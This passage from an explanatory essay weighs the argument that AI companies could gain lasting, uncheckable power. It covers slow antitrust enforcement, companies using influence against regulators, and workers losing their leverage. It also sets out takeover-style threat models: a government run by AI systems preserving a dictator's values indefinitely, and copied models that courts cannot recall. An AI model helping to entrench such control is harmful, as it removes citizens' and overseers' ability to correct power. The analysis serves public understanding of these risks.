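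The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes another route in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). In the paper's worst case, governments support the leading AI companies for national security reasons, which lets the companies raise money cheaply and buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and other businesses. Once a customer had dismissed its staff and reorganised its work around AI, the developer could also raise its price and take much of the customer's profit.

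That customer could switch if a rival offered a similar model. Carvalho accepts that the release of DeepSeek's cheap R1 model in January 2025 made lasting dominance by the leading developers less likely. He thinks the profits might then go to companies that build applications on the models, much as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the companies that supplied its equipment. AI also faces physical limits because it depends on a few chipmakers and enormous amounts of electricity. Hadshar agrees that a shortage of computing power would slow things down.

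Fast growth also has a precedent. Standard Oil's share of refining rose from 4 to 90 per cent in nine years, doubling about every two years. But Standard Oil did this in one industry, whereas an AI company could enter many at once. The first premise is therefore plausible even if growth stays far below recent rates, though competition may keep any single company from getting most of the benefit.

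### Slow checks and ways to speed them up

Hadshar told Qureshi that today's checks evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and she doubts they will work at AI speeds. 80,000 Hours adds that if progress is very rapid, elections could be too far apart to have much influence. Telephones, computers and email did not make American monopolisation cases noticeably shorter, which supports both points.

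But regulators and courts can sometimes act before a case ends. In 2026, the European Commission imposed interim measures on Meta that changed the company's conduct while the investigation continued. American judges can also issue preliminary orders if the government shows early on that it is likely to win.

Officials can act faster still if a company needs their permission. The Shanghai exchange could stop Ant in a day because Ant could not sell its shares there without a listing. Towns can refuse data centres, and merger reviewers can challenge a deal before it closes. Carvalho would have reviewers consider how much of the whole economy someone controls, as well as their share of particular markets. An investor could buy 51 per cent of a $100 billion company, which then buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, each of which buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $1 billion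 each. The investor would then control companies worth $300 billion but be entitled to only about 30 per cent of their profits. If the companies were in different markets, an ordinary review might find nothing wrong. Even a broader review would cover only acquisitions.

When deterrence works, it involves no delay. Google had already stopped giving its exchange a first or last look at bids by the time a judge banned the practice. But a company has little reason to fear a five-year case if it expects to be too powerful to punish by the time the case ends.

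Enforcers could also use AI. Collecting the evidence against Standard Oil took 21 months, and a current system could search the whole record in minutes. Hadshar wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have the best systems, so that the executive branch isn't the only part of government that can keep up. But the company would have AI too, perhaps better AI, and could use it to produce more arguments for the court to answer. Much of the remaining time is spent on hearings, replies and appeals, the protections Alibaba gave up. AI might shorten a five-year case considerably, but cutting it to a few months would probably mean giving up some of those protections.

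### Power used against the checks

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that influence over government, business or public opinion can be used to sway the other two just as easily as to provide the check on them that people often expect. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking.

Carvalho explains how AI companies could gain a stronger hold than that. If AI put many people out of work, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help. The government would have to negotiate with AI companies over new taxes, and the companies could demand a say in how it spent the money. They could also punish critics by denying them the best models or giving them a slightly worse version, and the critics might never be able to prove it. Barnett cites a report that one AI company has apparently funded an AI-generated news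 site devoted to discrediting critics.

Growing power also creates opponents. Hadshar accepts that if a tiny group gained control, almost everyone would lose, including many of today's rich and powerful and the staff of AI companies that had fallen behind. This objection has some support from events in 2026, when AI money went to both sides in the midterms and voters turned against data centres.

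Hadshar replies that people may not notice what is happening, or may be distracted by a war or mass unemployment. She adds that some of the elites who could resist might be making too much money from their investments to want to. The 2026 votes don't refute her, because a data centre is easy to notice. The third premise is therefore more convincing for power that is hard to see than for power that disturbs people living nearby.

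### Whether the result could last

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most general reason to think the loss could be permanent. Even the cruellest states of the past needed people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, which limited how badly they could treat everyone. If AI did all this work, the limit would disappear. 80,000 Hours adds that a government run by AI systems might preserve a dictator's values indefinitely, even after the dictator's death.

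Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it, and nobody has found a way to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A court could divide an AI company's offices and data centres among new owners, as one did with Standard Oil's subsidiaries, but it could not recall a model that someone had secretly copied. Barnett also finds no clear point of no return, so governments might learn only afterwards that they had waited too long.

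Barnett's paper gives only limited support to the fourth premise, though. It is about whether governments can still restrain AI development, a narrower question than whether they can restrain powerful companies, and it classes the companies' political influence as reversible. According to the paper, a handful of factories also make nearly all advanced AI chips, and as long as that remains true, governments can apply pressure effectively there.

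*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, raises another objection, which is that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for ten years, even a check as slow as American antitrust law would have time for two cases.

The last of the four premises is the most dangerous to be wrong about, and it has the least evidence because no society has yet depended on AI to that degree.

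### If workers lose their leverage

Hadshar's deepest worry is that most people would have nothing valuable left to withhold. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, and employers and governments have needed them for most of that time. If AI could do their jobs, a strike would no longer hurt an employer. A government that relied on automated weapons would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

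Carvalho argues that elites historically shared power because they had to. He draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century to prevent revolution. He thinks AI could also take away the tax base that pays for public services. A rich family that owns a car factory, for example, could convert it to make robots that grow the family's food and clean its house. The family would no longer sell cars or pay wages, and it would buy little, so there would be little to tax.

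States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison because many of them largely ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive the loss of the economic pressures that helped create them.

Pensions are another reason for doubt. Carvalho himself writes that no American government could end Social Security, the public pension system. Most of its recipients no longer work, but their votes protect them. He could reply that today's workers defend the system too, because they fund it and expect to benefit from it later.

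Qureshi raised a related objection, that people who had fought for the vote would never let anyone take it away. Hadshar agreed that countries like the United States would probably keep their elections, but she fears the elections would stop deciding much. Parties might choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies, and the candidates would compete to offer the most generous payments to people without jobs. Meanwhile, a small group would decide foreign policy and investment. The state payments would also leave citizens dependent on the government they were supposed to control.

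People used both kinds of leverage in 2026. The residents who opposed data centres used their votes and the law on building permits, which they could have done without jobs. But the OpenAI employees whose objections led Greg Brockman to cancel a political donation had influence partly because the company needed them. If AI systems did their work, this check would disappear even if Americans could still vote.

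Workers might also notice the change late. In a simplified model from *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before it is complete. Workers would have the least reason to organise while they still had the power to strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking the shares of national income that go to workers and to AI systems, which could give some warning while wages were still rising.
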